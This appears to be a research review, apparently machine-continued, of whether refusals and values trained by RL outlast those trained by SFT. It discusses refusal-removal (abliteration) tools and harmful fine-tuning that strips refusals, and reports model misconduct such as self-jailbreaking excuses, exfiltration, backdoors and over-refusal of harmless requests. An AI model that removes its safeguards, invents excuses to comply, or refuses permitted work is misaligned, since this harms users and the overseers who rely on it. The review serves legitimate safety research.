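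Ai2 publishes the checkpoints from each stage of Olmo 3's training, so researchers could run a better test by applying the same edits to the model just before and just after RL. Architecture, size and earlier training would be held constant. The test would measure what RL adds to refusals that the model has already learned from SFT and DPO, which is similar to how most released models are trained.

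The other pairs are even harder to interpret. The newer Qwen models use a different mix of attention mechanisms from the older ones, and the newer model in the small pair has fewer weights. Several of the newer models also handle images, and the training data changed in every family. Any of these differences could make an edit work better or worse.

### Testing with reasoning switched off

Young switched reasoning off in every test, including for the two newer Qwen models, which normally write a trace before they answer. The study therefore provides no evidence about what happens to reasoning traces after refusal removal, or about whether traces protect refusals. Each model gave one response per request, of at most 512 tokens.

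It is unclear which way this affects the results. In the steering experiments by Yang and colleagues, reasoning traces written before the intervention helped to preserve refusals, but traces written during it helped to undo them. Allowing an edited Qwen model to reason might therefore restore its refusals or make it more likely to comply.

Switching reasoning off also makes the comparison between generations uneven, because the older Qwen models answer without a reasoning trace anyway. If the developer taught the newer models to refuse partly by reasoning about the request, Young's tests left out the part of their behavior that RL was most likely to have strengthened.

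### An earlier comparison, and losses in mathematics

*Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) compared four direction-based tools on 16 models with 7 to 15 billion weights. Only one tool worked on all 16. Scores from before and after refusal removal are available for only three tools and three models, all of which are ordinary chat models.

The largest effects were in grade-school mathematics, where the best and worst results both came from Yi-1.5-9B. It solved 70.9% of the problems before refusal removal. This fell by 18.8 points to 52.1% after removal with a tool that searches through many candidate edits, and rose by 1.5 points to 72.4% with a tool that makes a single edit. The margin of error on each score is about 2.5 points, so the gain could be noise, but the loss is too large to be.

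| Tool | Average change in mathematics | Yi-1.5-9B alone |
|---|---|---|
| Searches through many edits | −7.8 points | −18.8 |
| First single-edit tool | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| Second single-edit tool | −0.3 | −0.4 |

On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the average loss was below 1 point for every tool.

The single-edit tools look better here, but Young reports refusal rates only for the tool that searches. A tool that changed nothing would also have scored well on this comparison. A fair test would bring each model down to the same refusal rate and then compare the damage.

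Yamaguchi and colleagues found that reasoning models typically lost 5% to 30% of their original score. Yi-1.5-9B lost a similar share, 26.5%, on much easier problems and without a long reasoning trace. Heavy losses are therefore not limited to reasoning models, and a poorly chosen edit may explain some of them.

The search is supposed to prevent this by limiting how much an edit changes the model. In the 2026 study, however, the limit covered only the first token of each response to a harmless request. Among the edited models in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, change in that first token was almost unrelated to loss of ability. Change measured over whole answers predicted the losses better. A first-token check should be even weaker for a reasoning model, whose answer may come thousands of tokens later.

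Tools also improve, which changes how resistant a model appears. In the 2025 study, Qwen2.5-7B still refused 42 of 100 harmful requests after the search. In the 2026 study, three direction-based methods in a newer version of the same tool left the same model refusing 12% to 21% of requests. The two studies used different requests and scoring, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

### Errors in scoring refusals

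Some of these differences may come from the way researchers count refusals. Young scored the same responses both with WildGuard and by searching for stock phrases, and measured the agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For the unedited models, the two methods agreed on about 92% of responses. Both labeled about 80% of responses as refusals, so they would have agreed about 70% of the time by chance. That gives a kappa of (0.92 − 0.70) ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.73. For the larger models after removal, agreement fell to about 72% and chance agreement to 53%, so kappa was (0.72 − 0.53) ÷ 0.47 ≈ 0.40.

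Phrase searches count more refusals than classifiers do, mainly because edited models often answer a request and add a warning. A phrase search over the full response counts many of these answers as refusals because they contain words such as "illegal". For the eight community releases, the phrase search found refusals in 22.9% of responses and WildGuard in 6.4%. The 2025 study had the same problem. In a check of 900 responses, its phrase search counted about 28% as refusals, while a separate classifier counted about 4%.

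A phrase search can also miss refusals by reasoning models. In the sample that Yang and colleagues labeled by hand, it detected only 36% of the refusals, though it never misclassified a compliant answer as a refusal.

The two errors together could reverse a comparison. Suppose that a reasoning model refuses half of all harmful requests and that a phrase search again finds 36% of those refusals, for a measured refusal rate of 18%. The phrase search would give the community releases a rate of 22.9%, although according to WildGuard they refused only 6.4%. The reasoning model would then appear less resistant, even though it refused about eight times as often.

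Using only the first 100 tokens of each response brought the phrase search and WildGuard to nearly the same overall refusal rate for Young's edited models. But their rates for individual models still differed by 7 points on average, in either direction, which is enough to create or hide many of the differences between older and newer models.

WildGuard makes mistakes too, and nobody has checked it against human labels on edited models. Ai2 also trained both OLMo models on some of the prompts it had used to train WildGuard. When Young rescored the responses with a judge from the Qwen team, the OLMo difference after direction-based removal fell only from 36.9 to 32.3 points, so at least this result doesn't depend on the choice of judge.

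Scoring also affects which edits get tested. The search program chooses among its 100 candidate edits by counting stock refusal phrases, so it can choose an edit that rewords refusals over one that removes more of them. If newer models refuse in less predictable language, the program will choose worse edits for them, and they will seem more resistant to refusal removal than they are.

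## Experiments that fine-tune against trained-in values

Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of RL, because the models differ in too many other ways. Fine-tuning experiments can isolate it better, because the researchers control at least part of the training. Most of the experiments below concern broader values, such as honesty and care in giving advice, and some include refusals. None of them teaches a model the same values separately by SFT and by RL and then tries to undo both.

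### OpenAI's training on beneficial traits

The most direct evidence that RL can make values last comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 95% standard RL data and 5% conversations in which good conduct earned reward. This model outscored one trained with the same amount of purely standard RL on 44 of 53 independently built evaluations.

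The conversations covered 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). Each trait appeared in settings from medicine to engineering, with written criteria for a good response. For example, in a conversation about a risky firmware update, the model might earn reward for proposing to install it in reversible stages.

The reward seems to have mattered more than the conversations. When the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model did not improve significantly on any of the ten evaluations they checked.

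### Fine-tuning toward bad medical advice

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested whether the good behavior would last by fine-tuning the trait-trained model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. They did the same to a version of the model from before RL. The table shows how far each model's scores fell on five evaluations. Higher scores are better on all five, so a smaller drop means more of the good behavior survived.

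| Evaluation | Loss, model before RL | Loss, trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's rules for model behavior | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The first two evaluations test medical answers, which the fine-tuning targeted directly, and the other three test general behavior. The model before RL got much worse on those three too. This effect is known as emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects.

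RL mainly limited how far the damage spread beyond the behavior under attack. On the three general evaluations, the trait-trained model lost an average of 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model. On the two medical evaluations, which measured the behavior under attack, it lost an average of 0.26, compared with about 0.33, so RL prevented only about a fifth of the damage there.

Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals usually trains directly against them, so the medical results are probably the better guide to how long refusals would last. If refusals behave like the values in this test, RL would offer modest protection against such training. When someone fine-tunes a model on one kind of harmful request, RL might do more to preserve its refusals of other kinds.

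The starting scores could also explain part of the difference. RL had probably raised the trait-trained model's scores before the harmful fine-tuning began, and in the equation that Huang and colleagues derived, behavior that is already close to perfect changes slowly at first. A related model, trained on the health conversations alone, scored 0.983 out of 1 on the alignment questions after RL.

### Why the comparison doesn't isolate the trait training

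Only one of the two models in the fine-tuning test had been through a large amount of RL, so they differed in more than the trait reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't show whether the trait training caused the persistence. Large-scale RL may entrench some good behavior whatever it rewards, and the trait data may be only one way to get that effect.

The researchers had a model trained with the same amount of RL, all of it standard, which could have helped to separate these explanations. They used it in a different test, where a prompt told each model to play a harmful role. The figures are average scores on five health and mental health evaluations.

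| Prompt | Standard RL | Trait-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Give bad medical guidance | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Give disallowed mental health responses | 0.184 | 0.423 |
| Give careful medical guidance | 0.483 | 0.548 |

The harmful medical role lowered the standard model's score by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. Both models improved by about 0.09 when the prompt asked for careful guidance, so the trait-trained model hadn't stopped responding to instructions. Both had received the same amount of RL, so the trait training itself must have added resistance. But a prompt doesn't change the weights, and a model that resists a harmful prompt can still become harmful if someone retrains it.

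Neither test included a model that had learned the traits by SFT. The model before RL had received no trait training, so the fine-tuning test compares a model with extra training in good conduct to one without it. SFT on good answers to the same conversations might have produced values that last just as long.

Refusals explain some, but not most, of the trait-trained model's better behavior. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the model with standard RL. When Jagadeesh and colleagues excluded cases where either model refused, the trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations.

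The study also tested whether a second model could detect bad behavior by reading the chain of thought. The monitor's score is the share of bad behavior it catches multiplied by the share of acceptable behavior it correctly passes. In a test of scheming, the score was 0.740 after standard RL and 0.907 after trait training, with smaller gains in two other tests. These scores come from before the harmful fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the reasoning remains as easy to monitor once someone has trained the model to behave badly.

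### How much later training disturbs existing values

A second group of experiments also compares SFT with RL, but with their roles reversed. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with four released models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights that their developers had already aligned. They trained each model further on mathematics or programming, using either SFT or RL with checkable rewards, and measured how much 15 aspects of its behavior changed, including refusal, truthfulness and the tendency to agree with the user.

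| | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift, in percentage points | 4.96 | 1.53 |
| Results that clearly shifted | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
| Results that stayed equivalent to the original | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Unclear | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Under SFT, 28 of the 60 results improved and 30 got worse, with changes ranging from a loss of 26 points to a gain of 18. The 4.96 figure therefore measures how much SFT changed the models' behavior, for better or worse. Much of the change had already appeared at the first checkpoints, so stopping the training early would not reliably have prevented it.

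These shifts, like the forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues measured, show how strongly each method overwrites what a model has already learned, not how well the method's own results last. Here, SFT and RL were the later training, whereas a model such as R1 is trained with RL first and someone else fine-tunes it afterward. A method could disturb old behavior very little and still produce new behavior that the next round of training easily removes.

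RL may shift models less than SFT does partly because of the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point. Elcock and colleagues added a similar penalty to SFT for two of the models. As they made it stronger, the average shift fell from 4.68 points to 2.29. The penalty also limited improvements, because it preserves the original behavior whether good or bad.

The text used for SFT also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that RL strengthens every strategy that already works for a model, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in its examples. In its experiments, a Gemma model trained on examples written by Qwen3-32B forgot much more broadly than a Qwen model trained on the same examples, and the Qwen model outperformed the RL-trained models on GPQA Diamond.

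RL may also disturb a model less than SFT because the model learns less from it. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept more of its internal circuits after RL on science questions than after SFT, even where its outputs were no closer to the original model's. But it also improved less at the new task after RL. Comparing the side effects of RL and SFT is fairest when both have produced the same gain.

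### Midtraining and the model's own answers

How a developer carries out SFT can also change how long its results last. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, studied two published versions of Qwen3-32B whose makers had taught them a philosophy of impermanence to reduce self-interested misconduct. One version learned it from example responses alone. The other was first midtrained on synthetic documents about the philosophy and then learned from the examples.

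The measure of misconduct was the average rate of murder and exfiltration (taking data out without permission) in simulated scenarios. De la Fuente and Conmy trained both versions further on harmless, unrelated instructions, with answers that the model had written itself. They then calculated how much of the improvement had disappeared:

share lost = (rate now − rate after the values training) ÷ (original rate − rate after the values training)

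The largest loss of the improvement from values training was 88% for the version with SFT alone and 39% for the version with midtraining. If the original model misbehaved 40% of the time and values training reduced this to 10%, those losses would raise the rate back to about 36% and 22%, respectively. Each measured loss comes from a single training run, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than the exact sizes.

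Extra training removed most of the philosophy from the first version of the model, even though that training was not aimed at it. The model's score on the GPQA Diamond science test recovered over the same period, so a developer who tracked only its abilities would have thought the extra training had improved the model.

De la Fuente and Conmy also tried adding to the values training the model's own answers to ordinary questions that had nothing to do with the philosophy. The table shows the results with and without these answers.

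| Training | GPQA Diamond | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | about 40% to 46% |
| Values examples alone | 48% | about 2% |
| Values examples mixed with the model's own answers | 69% | 4% |
| Values examples first, the model's own answers later | 71% | 41% |

The same kind of text preserved the model's abilities in both cases, but it also erased the new values when the model was trained on it afterward. Training a model on its original answers may pull it back toward its original behavior in general. The last row comes from a separate series of runs, so only the large difference in misconduct deserves much weight.

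The researchers report that the values survived later training better when the training mix had included the model's own answers. But the outcome varied with the kind of questions in the mix, and most of the comparisons were single runs. The researchers describe the comparisons as suggestive.

This only weakly supports the idea that RL produces durable behavior because a model learns from its own text. The text that helped contained no examples of the behavior. The values training worked less well when Qwen3-32B wrote the values examples itself, with misconduct at 12% instead of about 2%. De la Fuente and Conmy tested only SFT, and they say it is an open question whether the effects survive later RL.

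The experiments also show that training on text written by another model can impair reasoning. After one run on the values examples alone, which another model had written, Qwen3-32B reached a final answer on about 71% of the science questions, down from about 98%. Allowing longer responses didn't help, because the model wasn't running out of space. Mixing the model's own reasoning into the training data raised the share to about 96%. The model trained on the values examples alone was also less accurate than the original on the questions it finished, so unfinished traces explain only part of the drop in accuracy.

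### Fine-tuning models that learned refusals without RL

Xu, Gardiner and Belguith (2025) found in *The Dark Deep Side of DeepSeek* that harmful fine-tuning removed most refusals from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model distilled from R1. After the fine-tuning, its reasoning traces rarely included safety considerations.

That result doesn't test RL, because DeepSeek-AI made the distilled model by SFT alone. It shows that fine-tuning can remove refusals that a model learned by imitation or kept from an earlier stage, even when the model writes a long reasoning trace. Xu and colleagues compared the distilled model with Mistral-7B, a chat model from a different developer. The two models differ in base model, data and safety training as well as in whether they reason, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to reasoning.

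Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a controlled test in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They took models that had learned refusals through SFT or DPO and fine-tuned them on harmless data. The rate of unsafe answers rose from almost zero to as much as 85.7%, even with a small amount of data. Similar training lowered accuracy on science questions by only about 10%.

RL might make refusals last because it trains the model on responses the model writes itself. DPO doesn't need such responses, so comparing it with SFT doesn't test this possibility.

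Guo and colleagues measured the signals for refusal and compliance at each layer of a model. After the harmless fine-tuning, the refusal signal still rose through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended up higher. A few safety examples could restore the refusals. Starting the response with a fixed refusal-like phrase halved unsafe answers without further training.

To protect against this kind of failure, RL would have to strengthen the link between recognizing a harmful request and declining it. Strengthening recognition alone would do little, because recognition survived the fine-tuning. RL on reasoning traces could plausibly strengthen the link, since a trace that ends in the wrong decision earns a low score, but Guo and colleagues didn't test models trained that way.

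### The missing experiment

The controlled experiment outlined earlier could test values as well as refusals. Researchers would teach the same values to two copies of one base model, one by SFT and the other by RL, until the values were equally strong in both, and then fine-tune the copies identically. This would be enough to show whether the values last longer after RL, and two more copies would help explain why.

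| Copy | How it learns the values | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| SFT copy | Imitates responses written by another model | Standard for comparison |
| RL copy | Earns rewards for its own attempts | If it outlasts the SFT copy, RL gives more durable values |
| Imitation copy | Imitates the RL copy's best responses | If it lasts as long as the RL copy, the source of the text matters more than RL |
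| Mathematics copy | Same as the SFT copy, then RL on mathematics | If it outlasts the SFT copy, RL entrenches values it doesn't reward |

Jagadeesh and colleagues raised the alternative that a large amount of RL may entrench good behavior in general, and the mathematics copy addresses this possibility. Its training also resembles that of QwQ-32B and the larger Qwen3 models.

If the base model never refuses a harmful request, RL has no refusals to reward, so the researchers might have to give every copy a short round of SFT first. The experiment would then measure what RL adds to models that already refuse some harmful requests, which are also the models developers usually apply it to.

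Matching how strongly the copies refuse is harder than matching a single refusal rate. Two copies can both refuse 100 out of 100 test requests even if one would comply once in 200 attempts and the other once in 20,000. Testing them on harder requests, or measuring the probability each assigns to refusing, would reveal the difference. As in an ablation test, the copies' refusals should also match in length and variety.

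The later fine-tuning should have three versions, because the result may depend on the target. The first would train directly against the values, the second would teach bad behavior in one narrow subject, as OpenAI did, and the third would use only harmless examples. Each copy would need every version, both with and without reasoning traces in the examples.

Even identical examples may not challenge each copy equally. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on answers to ordinary questions. Human-written answers weakened its safety much more than the model's own answers to the same questions. If the later examples happened to resemble the SFT copy's own style, that copy would seem more durable than it is. Using examples from several sources would reduce this risk.

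Chance also has a large effect. Fraser and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the order of the examples. In the most variable case, the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. For five runs, a range of 9 points suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9. The standard error of the difference between two copies would then be

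one run each: 3.9 × √2 ≈ 5.5 points

five runs each: 3.9 × √(2 ÷ 5) ≈ 2.5 points

With a threshold of two standard errors, the researchers could miss a real difference of 10 points if they did one run per copy. With five runs per copy, they could detect a difference of about 5 points.

That calculation covers only the later fine-tuning. The training that teaches the values varies too, so the researchers would need to repeat it as well, ideally on several base models. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* illustrates this need with backdoors, which are behaviors that a model shows only when it sees a particular trigger. Whether later training removed a backdoor depended on the model and on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusted the weights when the backdoor was planted. In some cases the effect was the opposite of what an earlier paper had found.

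The researchers should record each copy's behavior and its score on unrelated tasks at many points during the fine-tuning. Afterward, they could retrain every copy on the original values. Copies that look equally unsafe could recover at very different speeds because of the faster relearning that Huang and colleagues found.

Labeling the trace and the answer separately at each of those points would show whether concerns disappear from a copy's trace before it starts to comply, or still appear there when it complies. If the researchers also varied what the RL rewarded, they could see whether refusals fail differently when the reward covers the trace as well as the answer.

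## Experiments that add refusals by fine-tuning, and their effect on reasoning

SFT can add safety refusals to a reasoning model as well as remove them, and a thousand examples can be enough. How much the training weakens the model's reasoning depends heavily on the text of those examples. The retrained model may also write reasoning traces that don't match its answers.

### What the training examples contain

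Each example has a request, a reasoning trace and an answer. If a user asks how to open a neighbor's front door while the neighbor is away, the trace might read, "This is someone else's home, and nothing suggests they agreed. I should decline," and the answer is a refusal. If the user is locked out of their own home, the trace might read, "They live there, so this is an ordinary problem. I'll explain how to find a locksmith," and the answer gives that explanation. Without examples that end in help, a model could learn to refuse any request that mentions a lock.

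Researchers usually build the fine-tuning dataset by having a reasoning model write the traces, then filtering them. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) and *RealSafe-R1* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) each describe a dataset made this way.

| Dataset | Examples | Who wrote the traces | What the filter kept | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
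| SafeChain | 40,000 | R1's 70-billion-weight distillation | Requests for which a classifier rated all five sampled responses safe | 55% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | R1, given a written policy for each type of harm | Responses with top marks from GPT-4o, balanced by topic and source | None |
| RealSafe-R1 | 15,000 | R1, told to refuse clearly harmful requests | Explicit refusals | None |

Zhang and colleagues avoided written policies because R1 sometimes used them to argue that a harmful request belonged in a less restricted category.

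Reasoning models learn more from safety examples that include reasoning traces. When Wang and colleagues trained R1's 1.5-billion-weight distillation on STAR-1, its average share of safe responses rose from 35.8% to 90.3%. With the traces deleted from the examples, it rose only to 54.1%. The gap was smaller for the 8-billion-weight distillation, which reached 94.6% with traces and 89.5% without them. Three ordinary chat models did slightly better without the traces, so safety training seems to work best in the format a model already uses.

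### Safety gains and changes in ability

Wang and colleagues tested STAR-1 on five distilled models, and it made all of them much safer. The table gives scores before and after, in percent. The last column is the average score on five tests of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge.

| R1 distillation | Safe responses | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | Average ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
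| Qwen 1.5B | 35.8 → 90.3 | 30.0 → 23.3 | 30.8 → 35.4 | 44.2 → 43.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 45.4 → 93.3 | 46.7 → 40.0 | 46.0 → 41.4 | 60.4 → 57.4 |
| Llama 8B | 55.7 → 94.6 | 33.3 → 33.3 | 41.4 → 38.4 | 56.3 → 55.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 64.5 → 95.6 | 50.0 → 53.3 | 61.6 → 56.1 | 70.2 → 68.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 68.4 → 96.1 | 73.3 → 66.7 | 56.6 → 61.6 | 74.8 → 76.1 |

Average ability fell by 1 to 3 points in four models and rose in the largest one. The AIME results deserve little weight because a change of 6.7 points is two problems out of 30.

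Fine-tuning on SafeChain had a weaker effect. Jiang and colleagues report that safe responses to StrongREJECT's requests rose from 36.4% to 53.4% in the 7-billion-weight distilled model and from 46.6% to 62.3% in the 8-billion one, while programming scores held up. When they instead paired SafeChain's requests with plain answers from GPT-3.5, safe responses rose above 95% in both models, but the 7-billion model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.3% to 14.5%.

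SafeChain reports that safety training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 16.7% to 43.3%, which is hard to believe. The same unmodified model scored 33.3% when Wang and colleagues tested it and 50.6% when Zhang and colleagues did. Zhang and colleagues averaged several sampled attempts, whereas the other two groups had the model always choose the most likely next token. In Zhang and colleagues' test, training on SafeChain lowered the score.

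| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Original | After SafeChain | After RealSafe-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully refused harmful requests | 24.5% | 25.0% | 87.0% |
| Fully refused harmless requests | 6.8% | 0.4% | 35.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.3% | 90.1% | 91.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 50.6% | 40.5% | 50.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 46.5% | 48.2% | 45.8% |

The requests in the first two rows come from XSTest, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones that sound similar, such as how to kill a Python process. The 7-billion-parameter version of RealSafe-R1 refused 98.0% of the harmful requests and 88.8% of the harmless ones, so it had mostly learned to refuse whatever sounded dangerous. The 32-billion-parameter version distinguished the two better, refusing 81.0% of the harmful requests and 18.8% of the harmless ones.

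Zhang and colleagues suspect that the model refused too much because its training data contained no harmless requests. The low figure for SafeChain, which contains many harmless requests, fits that explanation. An experiment by Wang and colleagues, who added up to 915 harmless examples to STAR-1, also fits it. Across two models, the share of harmless borderline requests that the models didn't refuse rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, while the share of safe responses fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

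Zhang and colleagues also report that average ability held steady or improved, but their average includes TruthfulQA, on which every model gained 3 to 8 points. On the other four tests, which cover mathematics, science and programming, the average fell by 0.8 to 1.9 points for four of the five models.

### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, found much larger losses. They started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that SFT had taught to reason, and trained it further on 1,000 safety examples. In one version, the examples were harmful requests from SafeChain with long, varied traces. In the other, DirectRefusal, every trace was the sentence "I should not answer this question!"

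| Stage | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse on all three ability tests than it had been before it learned to reason. Huang, Hu and colleagues call this loss of ability the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it more precisely:

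safety tax = reasoning score before − reasoning score after, or 0 if the score doesn't fall

Because this definition counts gains as zero, noise alone can produce a tax. If safety training has no real effect and a measured score is equally likely to rise or fall by 3 points, the average tax is 1.5 points, even though the average change is zero.

Reasoning seems to suffer less when the fine-tuning examples resemble text the model would write anyway. Fine-tuning on SafeChain, whose traces came from an R1 distillation, lowered the GPQA score of R1's 32-billion-parameter distillation by 1.0 point, compared with 7.1 points for s1.1-32B and 8.1 for LIMO-32B, another reasoning model built on Qwen. Fine-tuning on DirectRefusal lowered the R1 distillation's score by 15.2 points. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that the source of the training text matters a good deal for forgetting.

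Preserving most of a model's reasoning ability is not much use, though, if the training doesn't reduce harmful answers. SafeChain only reduced the R1 distillation's harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%, and LIMO-32B's rose slightly even though it lost reasoning ability. Huang, Hu and colleagues left out SafeChain's harmless requests, which may have made the loss of reasoning ability larger than it would be with the full dataset.

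Changing the training method may also reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an approach that freezes the weights most important for reasoning while the model learns to refuse.

### Whether RL adds refusals at a lower cost

Huang, Hu and colleagues tested only SFT. Jia, Baracaldo and Liu compared SFT with RL in *Beyond SFT* (December 2025). They used SFT to train two distilled reasoning models on three safety datasets, including R2D-R1, and used RL on the requests from STAR-1. AttaQ scores the safety of responses from 0 to 1, and AIR-Bench measures the share of risky requests refused. The reasoning figure is the average score on GPQA Diamond, MATH-500, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

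| Model | Training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | None | 0.37 | 0.26 | 54.5% |
| | SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 50.6% |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 52.7% |
| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 54.5% |
| | RL | 0.78 | 0.66 | 55.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 0.73 | 0.40 | 67.7% |
| | SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.75 | 0.43 | 59.9% |
| | SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 64.7% |
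| | SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 68.1% |
| | RL | 0.81 | 0.58 | 68.5% |

Jia and colleagues conclude that SFT gives inconsistent safety gains and often damages reasoning, and that RL does better on both counts. The safety gains from SFT are clearly inconsistent, since training on SafeChain made Qwen3-8B considerably less safe. The case for RL is weaker, because SFT on STAR-1 didn't lower either model's average reasoning score, and RL beat it by only 1.4 and 0.4 points. On GPQA alone, Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower after RL (58.3%) than after SFT on STAR-1 (59.8%).

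Using the same requests for RL and for STAR-1 makes the comparison fairer, but the two models still learned from different information. The SFT model imitated R1, while the RL model learned from a separate reward model with 8 billion weights, trained on many earlier judgments about good answers. RL could have done better because of the reward model, or because the model learned from its own text. SFT on the model's own highest-scoring responses would help separate these explanations.

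Jia and colleagues trained for five passes through STAR-1, one pass through each of the larger datasets, and 500 episodes of RL, so the amount of training differed as well. The AttaQ scores also come from a reward model, which could favor a model trained to score well on a similar reward model. AIR-Bench doesn't have that problem, and RL's lead there is larger. But AIR-Bench counts refusals, and neither benchmark tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, which is a serious omission given the results for RealSafe-R1.

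Results from a third model give some support to the idea that SFT works less well when the examples don't suit the model. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny by only 0.02, compared with 0.39 for the R1 distillation, although Granite started from a higher score. Jia and colleagues found that STAR-1's text was less predictable for Granite. RL improved Granite's score by more than 0.05.

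The study's results favor RL over poorly matched SFT, but they provide little evidence about durability, because Jia and colleagues didn't try to remove the refusals afterward. Training can also combine the two methods. *SAVeR²* starts with SFT on safety reasoning and continues with RL, the same order that OpenAI used for GPT-OSS.

### How harmless training can weaken refusals

In the safety-tax experiment, the model's rate of harmful answers had risen from 16.7% to 60.4% during ordinary reasoning training, before any safety examples. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) studied this kind of increase in published reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. The original models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's requests, a share that rose to between 60% and 95% after training on subjects such as mathematics and code.

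In roughly 20% to 60% of those unsafe answers, the model justified complying in its trace with an excuse that the user had never offered, such as that the user might be testing a shop's security or writing a story. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. Common phrases such as "maybe the user" didn't appear in the training data for s1.1, so the models hadn't simply copied the excuses.

The models could still recognize harm. Asked directly, they classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe, and in more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking traces they acknowledged that the request was harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach then had one model rewrite each sentence that contained an excuse until the excuse was gone. The original sentences raised an internal measure of compliance by 3.1 and lowered one of perceived harm by 2.9. The rewritten sentences changed each measure by no more than 0.2, so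 the excuses affected the model's internal state.

Jiang and colleagues restored safe behavior in R1's 7-billion-parameter distillation by forcing it to leave its reasoning trace empty, so that it could not make excuses for complying. The share of safe responses to StrongREJECT's requests rose from 36.4% to 99.7%. The model could still refuse these requests after training, but it usually didn't when it reasoned first.

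Some of the affected models had received only RL as their reasoning training, so RL on problems with checkable answers doesn't reliably protect existing refusals. This matters for QwQ-32B and the larger Qwen3 models because much of their RL was of this kind. However, Yong and Bach limited traces to 500 tokens, and some models might have gone on to refuse in a longer trace.

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, call the broader effect reasoning-induced misalignment. They trained eight models on grade-school mathematics. Harmful responses rose by about 5 percentage points on average, with changes ranging from a fall of 0.4 to a rise of 14.2. When the training examples used the same kind of text but only required copying, the average rate of harmful responses barely changed.

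The effect was worse when the training data contained lazy reasoning. Yan and colleagues edited mathematical traces to include habits such as looking for easy confirmation or following instructions only partly, without making the answers wrong. Fine-tuning on these traces raised harmful responses by an average of 15 points. When the habits were edited out, the increase was 2 points, all of it from one model.

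*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the effect in Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights, but not in the 14-billion version, a Gemma model or a Ministral model. The paper counts the effect only when safety gets worse while reasoning holds steady or improves. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models, and the three safest were all reasoning models, including both sizes of GPT-OSS. A model can learn to reason and still refuse reliably if its developer trains for both.

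Adding safety examples to the reasoning data is one remedy. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B with 50 examples from STAR-1 mixed into its 1,000 reasoning problems. The retrained model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its scores in mathematics and science.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues use no safety examples in the fine-tuning data. They calculate a refusal direction, which they call the safety direction, then penalize training for moving the model along it:

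training loss = ordinary loss + penalty weight × average of (shift along the safety direction)²

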